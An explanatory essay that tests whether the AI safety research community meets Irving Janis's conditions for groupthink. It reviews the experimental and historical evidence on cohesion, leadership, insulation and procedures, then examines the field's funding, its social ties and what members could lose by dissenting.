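# Does the AI safety research community meet the conditions for groupthink?

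## What is groupthink, and what conditions did Janis say produce it?

In social psychology, groupthink is what happens when the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in a 1971 magazine article and developed the idea in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He had studied the small groups of officials behind some of the worst decisions in American foreign policy, and wanted to know how such able people could have approved such poor plans. People now use the term well beyond foreign policy, and some critics apply it to AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes.

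Janis thought that particular conditions cause groupthink, and that not every like-minded group falls into it. An observer can check whether a group meets those conditions without first deciding whether its beliefs are true.

In 1972, Janis defined groupthink as the thinking of people deeply involved in a cohesive group when their strivings for unanimity "override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller's 1993 critical review of the theory). He modelled the word on George Orwell's "doublethink" and meant it to sound bad. Agreement alone is not groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence is good. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article, Janis granted that all in-groups may have a mild tendency toward groupthink without harm to their decisions. He thought a group with clear roles and a tradition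 of critical inquiry probably decides better than any of its members would alone.

### The Bay of Pigs

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrongly believed that obsolete bombers could knock out Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that his army was so weak that the small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. According to Janis, none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

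Several officials doubted the Bay of Pigs plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, objected strongly in a memorandum but said very little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took him aside at a birthday party and told him that the President had decided and he should not push further. Three officials outside the group also objected, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass their objections on to it. In a later account quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, however, Rusk said that he had privately opposed the plan himself and had told President Kennedy that one of the three, Chester Bowles, was against it. So the President heard several objections, but the group never debated them together.

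### From conditions to bad decisions

Janis explained such cases as a causal chain. It starts with antecedent conditions, which are features of the group, its organisation and its situation that exist before discussion begins. These produce concurrence seeking, the tendency to look for agreement. The symptoms of concurrence seeking occur alongside defects in how the group decides, and these defects lower the chance of a good outcome.

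Concurrence seeking is the most important step in this chain, and Janis explained it as mutual support. People who share responsibility for a grave decision need to keep up their morale and self-esteem, and agreeing with one another helps. When one member holds back a doubt, the others take the silence for assent. Each of them then sees a unanimous group of people whose judgement they respect, and concludes that the shared view must be right.

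Janis argued that as a group becomes more cohesive, its members feel a stronger inner reluctance to cause disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. He distinguished this from silence under threat, where people know they disagree but don't say so. Fear plays a smaller part in his account because, he noted, people who feel accepted by a group worry less about being punished for speaking out, which by itself should lead to more dissent in a cohesive group.

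The symptoms of groupthink are an illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, shared rationalisations for dismissing warnings, stereotyped views of outsiders, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards", members who shield the rest from unwelcome information. A group with these symptoms considers few alternatives and few objectives. It does not re-examine the risks of its preferred plan or the merits of the plans it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that suits it, and does not plan for failure. These failures make a bad outcome likely, but a group can reason badly and still be lucky, so the outcome of a decision is weak evidence of how the group reasoned.

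### The seven conditions

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) traces four of Janis's seven antecedent conditions to his 1972 book, which drew on Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. Janis added the other three in 1982, after studying how President Richard Nixon's White House covered up its involvement in the Watergate burglary.

| Condition | Janis's category | Added |
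|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Cohesion | 1972 |
| Insulation | Structural fault | 1972 |
| Lack of impartial leadership | Structural fault | 1972 |
| Lack of methodical procedures | Structural fault | 1972 |
| Homogeneity of background and ideology | Structural fault | 1982 |
| High external stress, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's | Provocative situational context | 1982 |
| Temporarily low self-esteem | Provocative situational context | 1982 |

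Cohesion meant amiability, esprit de corps and the wish to belong, but it was hard to pin down in practice. Another psychologist, Bertram Raven, had mapped the relations among twelve men around Nixon and found little mutual liking. Loyalty to Nixon and a strong desire to be in the group held them together. Much of the disagreement between Raven and Janis was about who counted as part of the group. Janis answered, as Esser recounts, that only five men had made the crucial decisions and that those five were on good terms at the time.

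By insulation Janis meant a lack of contact with qualified outsiders who could criticise the group's views. The clearest example is the three officials whose objections Rusk never passed on to the group. To prevent insulation, Janis recommended that an organisation set up separate groups under different leaders to work on the same question, that members test the group's reasoning on trusted colleagues elsewhere, and that outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members. These remedies imply that having outsiders in the organisation is not enough unless their criticism reaches the people who decide.

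A leader can fail to be impartial by announcing a preference early or by running the discussion so that one side wins. Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions about the invasion than anyone else. But he let the CIA's men answer every tentative doubt immediately, without asking whether others shared it, and he did not call on Schlesinger when he polled the group at the crucial meeting. Janis contrasted this with the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. According to the unsigned *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, Secretary of State George Marshall revealed so little of his own opinion that George Kennan, the diplomat who led the working group, learned from a newspaper that Marshall had accepted its recommendations.

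Methodical procedures are settled ways of surveying options, raising objections and reconsidering a choice before it is final. The best evidence in Janis's material that they matter comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he counted as a success. Kennedy had changed how the group worked since the Bay of Pigs, but its membership was essentially the same. A group can follow a routine without being methodical in this sense. When President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in Vietnam at their Tuesday lunches, they scored each one for military advantage, risk to aircraft and pilots, the danger of drawing in other countries, and civilian casualties. Janis suspected that the checklist mainly made them feel justified, and it did not cover whether to bomb at all.

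Homogeneity refers to similarity in members' social backgrounds and ideology. Janis inferred this condition from the shared ideology of Nixon's circle. People who start from the same assumptions are less likely to notice them. But homogeneity doesn't always lead to groupthink. Kennedy's advisers were no more varied during the 1962 missile crisis, when they avoided it, than they had been the year before.

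Janis's stress condition has two parts. The group faces a threat of loss from outside, and its members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. The second part matters because a frightened group still has good reason to keep arguing if it expects to find a better answer. Without that hope, arguing seems only to take up time and lower morale.

Low self-esteem, in Janis's sense, is a temporary state that can be caused by recent failures, a task that seems too hard, or a moral dilemma in which every workable option looks wrong. He did not find it in the Watergate case. His account of Vietnam comes closer, since Johnson's advisers met repeated setbacks and found new reasons to continue after each one. Janis wrote more generally that when officials learn of failures, they begin to doubt the wisdom and morality of their past decisions, especially if former supporters criticize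 them, and that they draw together to reassure one another.

### Which conditions did he think necessary?

Aldag and Fuller report that Janis considered a moderate to high level of group cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. It is the only condition he treated as necessary. They class the structural faults and the provocative situational context as secondary conditions that make groupthink more likely. Janis never said how much each secondary condition adds, or whether some matter only in combination.

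Janis did not say how the conditions combine, so his theory has been read in several ways. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes three readings. In the strict reading, groupthink occurs only if all the conditions are present. In the additive reading, it grows stronger with each further condition. In a looser reading, the result depends on the particular set of conditions in each case. Janis himself sometimes seemed to favor the strict reading. In a 1989 passage quoted in *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), he wrote that a few symptoms are not enough for a diagnosis, and that nearly all of them must be found, together with the antecedent conditions and the defects in decision-making.

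Janis's own cases don't fit the strict reading well. Esser reports that in 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined them using a slightly different list of eight conditions, and found all eight in Watergate but only three in Pearl Harbor. If that count is roughly right, Janis cannot have required every condition in every case. In the most defensible version of the theory, cohesion is necessary, and the other six conditions on Janis's list raise the odds of groupthink by unknown amounts. How well experiments support even that version is a separate question.

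Janis did not list dependence on a few funders as a condition. He studied governments, where the question did not arise, but it matters for a research field that relies largely on grants. The closest conditions he did list are a lack of impartial leadership and insulation from outsiders. A large funder who signals which line of research looks promising is somewhat like a chairman who speaks first, and researchers whose money comes from people who already share their concerns have less need to persuade anyone else. But the similarity is limited, because a researcher who drops a criticism to keep a grant still believes it, while Janis was chiefly interested in people who had stopped believing their criticisms. Funding can therefore produce conformity that is not groupthink.

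### The AI safety community

The movement concerned about advanced AI formed largely outside computer science departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warned of AI systems that would improve themselves beyond human control. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of AI safety.) In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many early recruits to the field came through his writings and LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better and took up the subject early.

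Few academics worked on AI safety at first. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. The field drew money and more recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe".

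The community now includes several kinds of organisation. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers. Non-profits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with mentors. There are also university groups, grantmakers, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People move easily among these organisations. For example, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the government centre.

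People disagree about where the boundaries of the AI safety community lie. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They say many people in the field would probably accept a broad definition that covers any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on biased algorithms, privacy breaches and misinformation. In practice, researchers and organisations often treat such work as marginal and reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the practice to follow the broad definition, partly because a field's boundaries affect who reads and works with whom, and whom governments consult as experts.

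Uncertainty about who belongs to the group also affects the question of groupthink, as it did when Raven counted twelve men around Nixon and Janis counted five. The term "AI safety community" can refer to two populations. One is a narrow core of people at organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford who draw on the same few funders, attend the same events and read the same forums. The other is everyone who publishes on making AI systems safe, including many academics who have never met anyone from the core or who keep their distance from it. Naomi Saphra, for instance, studies a central safety topic, the inner workings of AI models, at Harvard. Yet Saphra told the publication Transformer that the community had aroused the kind of suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

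Cohesion in Janis's sense requires people who know one another and care about belonging, so the core of the AI safety community is a more plausible candidate for groupthink than the wider community. A finding about one group may not hold for the other. Defining members narrowly, as people who worry about catastrophe, also builds in some homogeneity, because they will all agree that catastrophe is worth worrying about even if each reached that view independently.

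## Does research support Janis's conditions, and can they apply to a whole field?

Janis drew his conditions from history and did not test them by experiment. Other researchers have tested them, but not often. Turner and Pratkanis count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years. Cohesion, the only condition that Janis treated as necessary, has received little support in these studies, while the structural faults have received more.

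### Laboratory experiments

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, describes the usual design of groupthink studies. Researchers put students in groups of three to six, give them 20 to 40 minutes to reach a decision, record the discussion and hand out questionnaires.

Matie Flowers ran one of the first such experiments in 1977, with 160 students in 40 teams. Some teams were cohesive, meaning that their members knew one another, and others were made up of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to be open and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. The students played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each student received some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many came out in discussion. Teams with open leaders used more of the facts and suggested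 more solutions. Cohesion made no difference, and Flowers proposed dropping it from the theory as a critical variable.

In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, 208 students in 52 teams recommended the order in which a company should lay off six employees. The cohesive teams had already worked together on class projects. Teams with directive leaders, who stated a preference early, discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's. Cohesion had a small effect, but it was the opposite of what Janis predicted, since members of the less cohesive teams held back more information.

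Another of Leana's results fits poorly with Janis's theory. Esser reports that students on teams with directive leaders went along with the leader's solution but privately agreed with it less. They seem to have complied without being convinced, whereas Janis mainly had in mind people who were convinced. McCauley found the same kind of compliance in two of Janis's own cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

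Most later experiments support Janis's claim that leadership matters. Esser counts four in favor and one with mixed results. But Aldag and Fuller object that the cause and the effect overlap. A leader who promotes one solution and discourages others will, almost by definition, leave the group with an incomplete list of alternatives. The experiments show that directive leaders narrow a discussion, but they give much less reason to think that this leads to worse decisions. Studies of leadership and cohesion generally failed to find that effect.

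The evidence on procedures has a similar weakness. In 1978, John Courtright told some student groups that their members were compatible, that they needed to cooperate and that time was short. These groups disagreed least, as Janis would predict. But people are likely to argue less when an experimenter has asked them to cooperate. Three of the four experiments on procedures in Esser's review give Janis at least some support.

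Only one experiment in the review tested insulation. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari studied 45 teams of business students who competed in a management simulation. The more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis expected. They also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not expect.

Each of these experiments tested only a few conditions. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tried to test the whole model at once, using 256 students in 64 groups of four. Each group spent 50 minutes on a role-playing exercise. Park measured 24 variables and tested 23 predicted relationships among them. According to Aldag, only two of the relationships were statistically significant in the direction Janis's theory predicts, while seven were significant in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was partly correct, but Aldag's view that the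 results were damning fits these numbers better.

Still, a failure of this kind is limited evidence, because Park's groups were brought together for the exercise and nothing real depended on their decisions. Janis had in mind officials who had a history together and were worried about a war. A student exercise can fairly test whether directive leaders restrict discussion, but it is poorly suited to testing how fear and loyalty affect a group over several months.

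### Historical cases

Historical studies avoid this problem, but they have few cases and no control over them. The most thorough is a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who examined Janis's seven original cases and three others he had suggested. They worked from particular historians' accounts and used a method called a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks statements by how well each describes the group. They then compared each case's ranking with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making.

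The comparison confirmed how Janis had classified his seven cases. It also placed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany with the groupthink cases. But two American military rescue missions did not fit: President Gerald Ford's operation to recover the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and President Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to free the hostages in Iran.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted concurrence seeking, while cohesion and the provocative situational context (stress) predicted it only weakly. However, the analysis combined the faults into one measure, so we can't tell from it whether, say, insulation matters more than homogeneity. It also used only ten cases and relied on historians who knew how each one turned out.

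McCauley's re-examination of Janis's cases supports the same conclusion. He treated the missile crisis as two decisions, which gave him six examples of groupthink and two of its absence. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, homogeneity, and a leader who promotes a preferred solution. Cohesion and external threat were present in all eight decisions, so neither helps separate the good decisions from the bad. Cohesion may still be necessary for groupthink, as Janis claimed, but on its own it is little evidence that a group suffers from it.

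Even the better predictors were far from reliable. Aldag and Fuller counted how often the other six conditions on McCauley's list appeared. These conditions were present 21 times of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions, and 5 of 12 in the other two decisions. Without Watergate, the count for the groupthink decisions falls to 15 of 30, or half.

Some of the best evidence that methodical procedures help prevent groupthink comes from a jury. The jurors in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug trafficking trial met five of Janis's seven conditions, but no leader pushed a verdict and the jury worked methodically. Christopher Neck and Moorhead, who studied the case, found no symptoms of groupthink and credited this mostly to the procedures.

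The table gives a rough verdict on each condition.

| Condition | Experiments | Historical cases | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Mostly no effect, some effects opposite to Janis's prediction | Weak link to concurrence seeking | Mostly absent |
| Insulation | One study, with mixed results | Among McCauley's best predictors | Mixed |
| Lack of impartial leadership | Fairly consistent effect on discussion | Among McCauley's best predictors | Strong for narrower discussion, weak for worse decisions |
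| Lack of methodical procedures | Some support in three of four studies | Supported by the DeLorean jury | Mixed, mostly favourable |
| Homogeneity | No direct test in Esser's review | Among McCauley's best predictors | Mixed, from cases only |
| High external stress | Few effects | Weak link for the situational context as a whole | Mostly absent |
| Temporarily low self-esteem | No clear separate test | No clear separate test | Absent for want of testing |

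Some of these conclusions may change with better measurement, because results differ by the type of cohesion studied and threats created in a laboratory are not much like real ones.

### Is the theory worth keeping?

Aldag and Fuller think that starting from fiascos is a more basic problem than measurement. People who know that a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group reasoned badly, so researchers who start from fiascos are likely to find faults whether or not those faults caused the failure. This method also leaves out the most important comparison, which is with successful groups. If those groups are just as cohesive and insulated, then these features don't explain the fiascos.

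Critics also say the concept is loose. No study has found the full set of conditions, symptoms and defects occurring as Janis predicted. Defenders of the theory sometimes treat a few of the symptoms as sufficient evidence, but some symptoms, such as confidence in the group's decision and pressure to agree, appear in most groups that make decisions.

James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official report on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and found twice as many that indicated groupthink as counted against it. The balance shifted further towards groupthink in the last 24 hours before the launch. But Aldag and Fuller point out that groups normally converge on a decision as a deadline approaches. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell normal convergence from the harmful kind.

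In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He argued that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options largely by the political consequences, especially the damage that backing down might do to their reputations, and that the wish to keep a close group together had mattered less than Janis thought. Rose summarises the new evidence as pointing to politics and not necessarily to groupthink.

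Kramer's argument weakens two of the cases from which Janis derived his conditions, though it does not show that the conditions are harmless. It also suggests asking what the members of any group that looks conformist would lose by changing their minds. A president who fears looking weak, for example, may stick to a bad plan even if all his advisers speak freely.

In a qualified defence of Janis's model, Turner and Pratkanis accept that the evidence is equivocal but argue that a failed test may reflect a vague theory, a poor experiment or both. Most experimenters treated cohesion as mutual liking. Turner and Pratkanis think groupthink depends instead on whether members see themselves as a group and want to protect a favourable image of it, and that it is most likely when something threatens that image. They also find that the looser reading of Janis's model fits the evidence best.

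This revision is reasonable, and it explains why putting friends together in a laboratory had so little effect. But if the effect of each condition depends on all the others, almost any result can be made to fit the theory after the fact. Turner and Pratkanis themselves criticize people who accept groupthink because it sounds right, and they find it ironic that a theory about excessive conformity owes some of its popularity to uncritical agreement.

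The evidence supports using Janis's conditions as a set of questions to ask about a group. Questions about leadership and procedures deserve the most weight, followed by those about insulation and homogeneity. No one has shown that counting the conditions a group meets is a valid way to diagnose groupthink.

### What if groupthink is everywhere?

In 2005, the social psychologist Robert Baron accepted that research had largely failed to support Janis's more ambitious predictions. But he concluded that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had supposed, and that Janis's conditions are therefore too demanding.

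Baron's alternative to Janis's model, the ubiquity model, has three conditions: members identify with the group at least to some extent, the group has a recognisable shared view or norm on the question, and members lack confidence in their own ability to answer it. Members need not be friends, face a crisis or have a domineering leader. Under these conditions, people look to the group for the answer, keep some doubts to themselves and often end up with a more extreme version of the view they began with.

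There is good evidence that people conform even with strangers. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several strangers had given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the strangers at least some of the time. Baron's model also helps explain why cohesion didn't have the expected effect in Flowers's study. If conformity is common among strangers, friendship between group members may add little to it.

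If Baron is right, a group can be prone to groupthink without meeting Janis's conditions. AI safety researchers might defer too readily to a shared view even if they were loosely connected, in regular contact with critics and under no unusual stress. This would be particularly likely on questions where it is hard for any individual to be confident, such as how a future AI system will behave. Finding that the community does not meet Janis's conditions would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

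The same reasoning also weakens the case against the community. If nearly every group meets Baron's conditions, then mainstream machine learning researchers and people who think the risks of AI are exaggerated meet them too, and some conformity among safety researchers would not set them apart. A critic would have to show that safety researchers conform more than researchers in comparable fields, or have fewer ways of catching the resulting mistakes.

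Baron's model, in which conformity is nearly universal, has difficulty explaining why Kennedy's advisers did so much better in the missile crisis than at the Bay of Pigs. The most natural explanation is that their procedures had changed. So Janis may have been right about some of the things that prevent groupthink, even if he was wrong about its causes.

### From a committee to a field

All of these theories are mainly about groups that meet and decide something, which a research field doesn't do. A field may have thousands of members, most of whom will never be in the same room, and no one puts its beliefs to a vote. It has influential people but no chairman, so it would be a mistake to treat the AI safety community as one large committee.

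Janis's model applies fairly directly to some groups within the field, such as a grant panel choosing among proposals, the board of a non-profit, or the leadership team of a laboratory deciding whether an AI model is safe to release. Their members know one another, share responsibility and have to settle on a course of action. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) applied Janis's model to the leaders of seven large American companies, and a laboratory's leadership is much the same kind of group.

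Some researchers have applied the idea of groupthink to larger groups. Rose reports that McCauley thought groupthink was likely in large groups too, if members want to stay on friendly terms and treat criticism of an idea as a threat to the group. Another study found signs of groupthink in the American baseball umpires' decision to strike in 1999. But the umpires had a single decision to make together, which makes them more like a big committee than a field.

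Groupthink can affect a whole field only if something spreads the judgements of small groups to everyone else. In a 2009 article on groupthink in academia, Daniel Klein and Charlotta Stern suggested that hiring could do this. University departments choose their new members largely by majority, so a majority that prefers like-minded colleagues can grow with each appointment. The most prestigious departments also train many of the people whom other departments hire, so a view that prevails in them can spread through a discipline without anyone putting pressure on a colleague. Their argument was theoretical, but hiring could work in a similar way in AI safety, where a few organisations train many of the newcomers.

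If a funding panel turns down a line of research, few people will pursue it, and the lack of results can make the panel's judgement look better than it was. Citations can mislead more subtly, because a newcomer who reads ten papers with the same conclusion may take them for ten pieces of evidence when all ten rely on one earlier argument.

Each of these routes makes people's errors less independent. The 2017 review *Making better decisions in groups* describes how this can happen when people start out with similar experience and evidence, or when they adapt to one another's views through contact. Either way, pooling their judgements helps less. If *n* people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1,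 the average of a thousand researchers' estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and adding another thousand researchers would improve it very little.

A large field is therefore not automatically safer than a committee, but it can be if its parts make different mistakes. Ten grant panels that each suffer from groupthink do limited harm if they have different members and favourite ideas, since one may fund a project that another rejects. They do much more harm if several share members, or if all ten take advice from the same few experts.

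However, correlated errors can also arise without groupthink, if people who disagreed never joined the field or soon left it. Researchers cannot distinguish this from conformity by surveying current members. Better evidence would come from following people over time to see whether, after joining, they drop their doubts or stop voicing them without having learned anything new about AI.

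## How close-knit is the community, and is the bond friendship or the work?

Most tests of Janis's theory found little support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink, but they usually treated cohesion as one thing. Psychologists distinguish social-emotional cohesion, where members like one another and enjoy belonging, from task cohesion, where they all want the work to succeed. A group can have one without the other, as when orchestra players who aren't friends work well together, or a book club keeps meeting for the company after its members have stopped reading the books.

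Friendship and commitment to the work should affect decisions differently. Suppose a researcher spots a flaw in a colleague's experiment the night before the colleague presents it. If friendship holds them together, mentioning the flaw risks hurting a friend, while staying quiet has no immediate downside. If they mainly care about the result, staying quiet is the worse choice, because the error will waste everyone's effort. Most teams have some of each bond, so it matters which is stronger when they conflict.

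### What experiments show about the two bonds

Few early experimenters asked which kind of cohesion they were creating. Some told students, falsely, that their personalities were compatible, while others offered a prize to the best group or compared friends with strangers. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies of cohesion and decision quality and, as Esser reports, found no overall relationship. Their data did suggest that cohesion may go with worse decisions when it rests on liking between members rather than commitment to the task or pride in the group, and when the group is large. Nine studies are too few to settle the matter. If the pattern is real, a large group of committed friends would still be at some risk, since these results don't show that commitment cancels out the effect of liking.

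In a 1993 experiment, Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko separately varied groups' task cohesion (commitment to the work) and social-emotional cohesion (friendship). Members noticed the fewest symptoms of groupthink in groups with high task cohesion and low social-emotional cohesion. This suggests that committed friends will be more prone to groupthink than committed near-strangers. But the experiment relied on members' own perceptions, and people affected by groupthink may be poor at noticing it.

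There is much more evidence about how cohesion affects performance in general, including winning matches and finishing jobs as well as making decisions. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) combined 66 tests covering 8,702 people. More cohesive groups performed slightly better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among studies that measured existing cohesion instead of trying to create it, the correlation was 0.54 for sports teams and about 0.2 for real groups that were neither sporting nor military.

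Task commitment seems to account for most of the link between cohesion and performance. The link was stronger in studies whose measure of cohesion gave more weight to task commitment. Once Mullen and Copper allowed for that, liking and group pride made no detectable difference. Their results predict that a group with both strong friendships and strong task commitment will perform fairly well, but that the friendships will contribute little to its performance.

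They also found that success builds cohesion more than the reverse. In the seven studies that measured groups more than once, a group's performance correlated at 0.51 with its later cohesion, while its cohesion correlated at only 0.25 with its later performance. Sports teams get regular feedback on how well they perform. AI safety researchers can quickly answer some questions, such as whether a technique works on an existing model, but they can't yet check many of their claims about future systems. Shared success may have brought some of them closer, but a group that praised its own mistaken work would also feel successful.

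Michael Hogg and Sarah Hains argued in 1998 that groupthink depends on how strongly members identify with their group more than on friendship. They distinguished liking people as individuals from liking them as good representatives of one's group. In their experiment with small discussion groups, symptoms of groupthink were associated with group identification and the second kind of liking, and much less with friendship. If they are right, two researchers who became friends through rock climbing may be freer to disagree than two who barely know each other but both see themselves as part of a small group trying to prevent a disaster.

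Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, created a group identity of this kind in the laboratory. They gave some groups a label and had the members discuss what they had in common. They also warned some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Groups with both the shared identity and the threat made poor decisions, as the theory predicts, but so did groups with neither, which it does not predict. The experiment gives some reason to worry about a group whose members identify with it and feel its reputation is at stake, but it doesn't show that a strong identity is harmful in itself.

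Two other experiments suggest that the effect of cohesion depends on other conditions in the group. In 1984 Esser and M. R. Callaway had groups rank the items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival, and compared the rankings with those of experts. Their first analysis found nothing. When they regrouped the results by how cohesive members said their groups were, groups of medium cohesion had made the best decisions, and very cohesive groups without proper decision procedures had made the worst. Sorting the data a second time makes a chance pattern more likely, but this one fits the evidence that good procedures protect a group.

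In Thompson and Kray (1998), groups of friends cooperated better than other groups when each member could have gained by leaving the effort to everyone else. But close groups that received little respect from people in authority were more likely than others to keep investing in a failing course of action. Most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe concern for years, so its early researchers may have been in a similar position. The comparison is loose, and the field has become much more respectable since then.

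On balance, these experiments make friendship a weaker cause for concern than critics often assume, though none of them followed people who had worked and lived together for years. A group is probably at more risk of groupthink if its members also identify strongly with it, feel that others look down on it, and have no established way to raise objections.

### How close are people in AI safety?

Much of the field works in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. Some of these buildings are shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley, where people from several AI safety organisations work and can meet at lunch without arranging it.

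Effective altruists in general are much more spread out. Most live outside the movement's main hubs, and only about one in eight of those polled in 2024 lived in London or the Bay Area. But involvement is much higher in some of the hubs. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the most engaged category, as did about half of those in London and Washington, compared with about a quarter across the United States. People can agree with the movement's ideas without knowing anyone else who does, but those who work in the field are more likely to spend the week among people who share those ideas.

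Many of the ties are personal as well as professional. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. In effective altruist and rationalist circles, some researchers live with, date and socialise online with one another exclusively. Rationalists in Berkeley have long rented group houses together. For people who live this way, a colleague can also be a housemate, a partner's friend and a possible future employer.

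Some of these relationships connect people whose jobs require them to judge one another's work. Transformer reported in 2025 that Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the large funder. Counting Christiano's earlier jobs, the couple had links to a government evaluator, an independent evaluator, an AI company and a funder. The article argued that such ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. It gave no example of a decision that the marriage affected, and Transformer's sources thought people in the field generally handled such conflicts in good faith.

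Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so if anything the publication had a reason to play these connections down. Still, its account rests on interviews and impressions, and it doesn't count how many researchers share a house, have a partner in the field or spend most of their free time with colleagues. Reporters are also more likely to hear about researchers whose personal and professional lives overlap heavily than about those whose partners and friends work elsewhere, and rapid growth since 2022 has presumably brought in many more of the latter.

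There is even less direct evidence about task cohesion. In Transformer, critics of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users grant that most AI safety researchers are motivated by genuine concern about powerful AI. But people who share that concern may not share a task, since one may want to make a company's next model safer and another may want the company to stop building it.

No study has measured social-emotional or task cohesion in the AI safety community. Based on the reports, social ties in the Bay Area core are probably close, and given the field's stated purpose, commitment to the work is probably strong too. This evidence does not show which bond is stronger, or whether either one affects what people are willing to say.

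### Is this different from a university department?

If friendship among colleagues were enough to produce groupthink, nearly all academic fields would have it. Academics also marry their colleagues, so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs at the same university has a name, the "two-body problem". They cluster in a few cities, meet the same people at every conference and review the work of friends. In small fields the ties can be closer still, and a specialist in an obscure language may know everyone else who can read it. Close ties in AI safety are also partly a result of the field's size, since few people worked on the subject for close to a decade.

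One possible difference is that AI safety's social circle includes people who are supposed to check one another's work. A funder has to be willing to turn down a friend's proposal, and an evaluator to report that a friend's model is dangerous. Academic grant reviewers have the same problem, but a large discipline usually has a reviewer who has never met the applicant. Conflict-of-interest rules work well for a married couple, because one spouse can withdraw from the decision, but less well for a circle of friends. If everyone who knows the applicant withdraws, there may be nobody left who understands the proposal.

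The other candidate is how much a person could lose by leaving. A tenured historian who abandons a theory about the causes of a war keeps their job and house, and probably most of their friends. Someone who works for an AI safety organisation, lives in a group house and met most of their friends through the movement has more to lose. If they came to believe that AI posed little danger, staying in the job might feel dishonest, and leaving it could strain friendships and make living in the house awkward. People can see this coming, and may avoid thinking too hard about a question whose answer could disrupt their lives.

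Nobody has counted the people who lost friends or housing after leaving the field, so the extent of this is unknown, and plenty of friendships survive a change of job. The social risk is also much greater for some disagreements than others. Housemates can argue about whether it is more useful to study a model's inner workings or to test its behaviour and stay on good terms, but it is harder to tell them about a conclusion that makes the group's whole purpose look mistaken.

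Task cohesion gives less protection on this last kind of question. Committed researchers have strong reason to find mistakes in a safety technique, because they want it to work, and to catch errors that make AI look safer than it is. They have less reason to catch errors that make AI look more dangerous than it is, because correcting those would make their work seem less important. Doing a task well and believing it is worth doing are separate matters in the laboratory, but they are hard to separate in a field that people join because they think the danger is great.

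### What are close ties good for?

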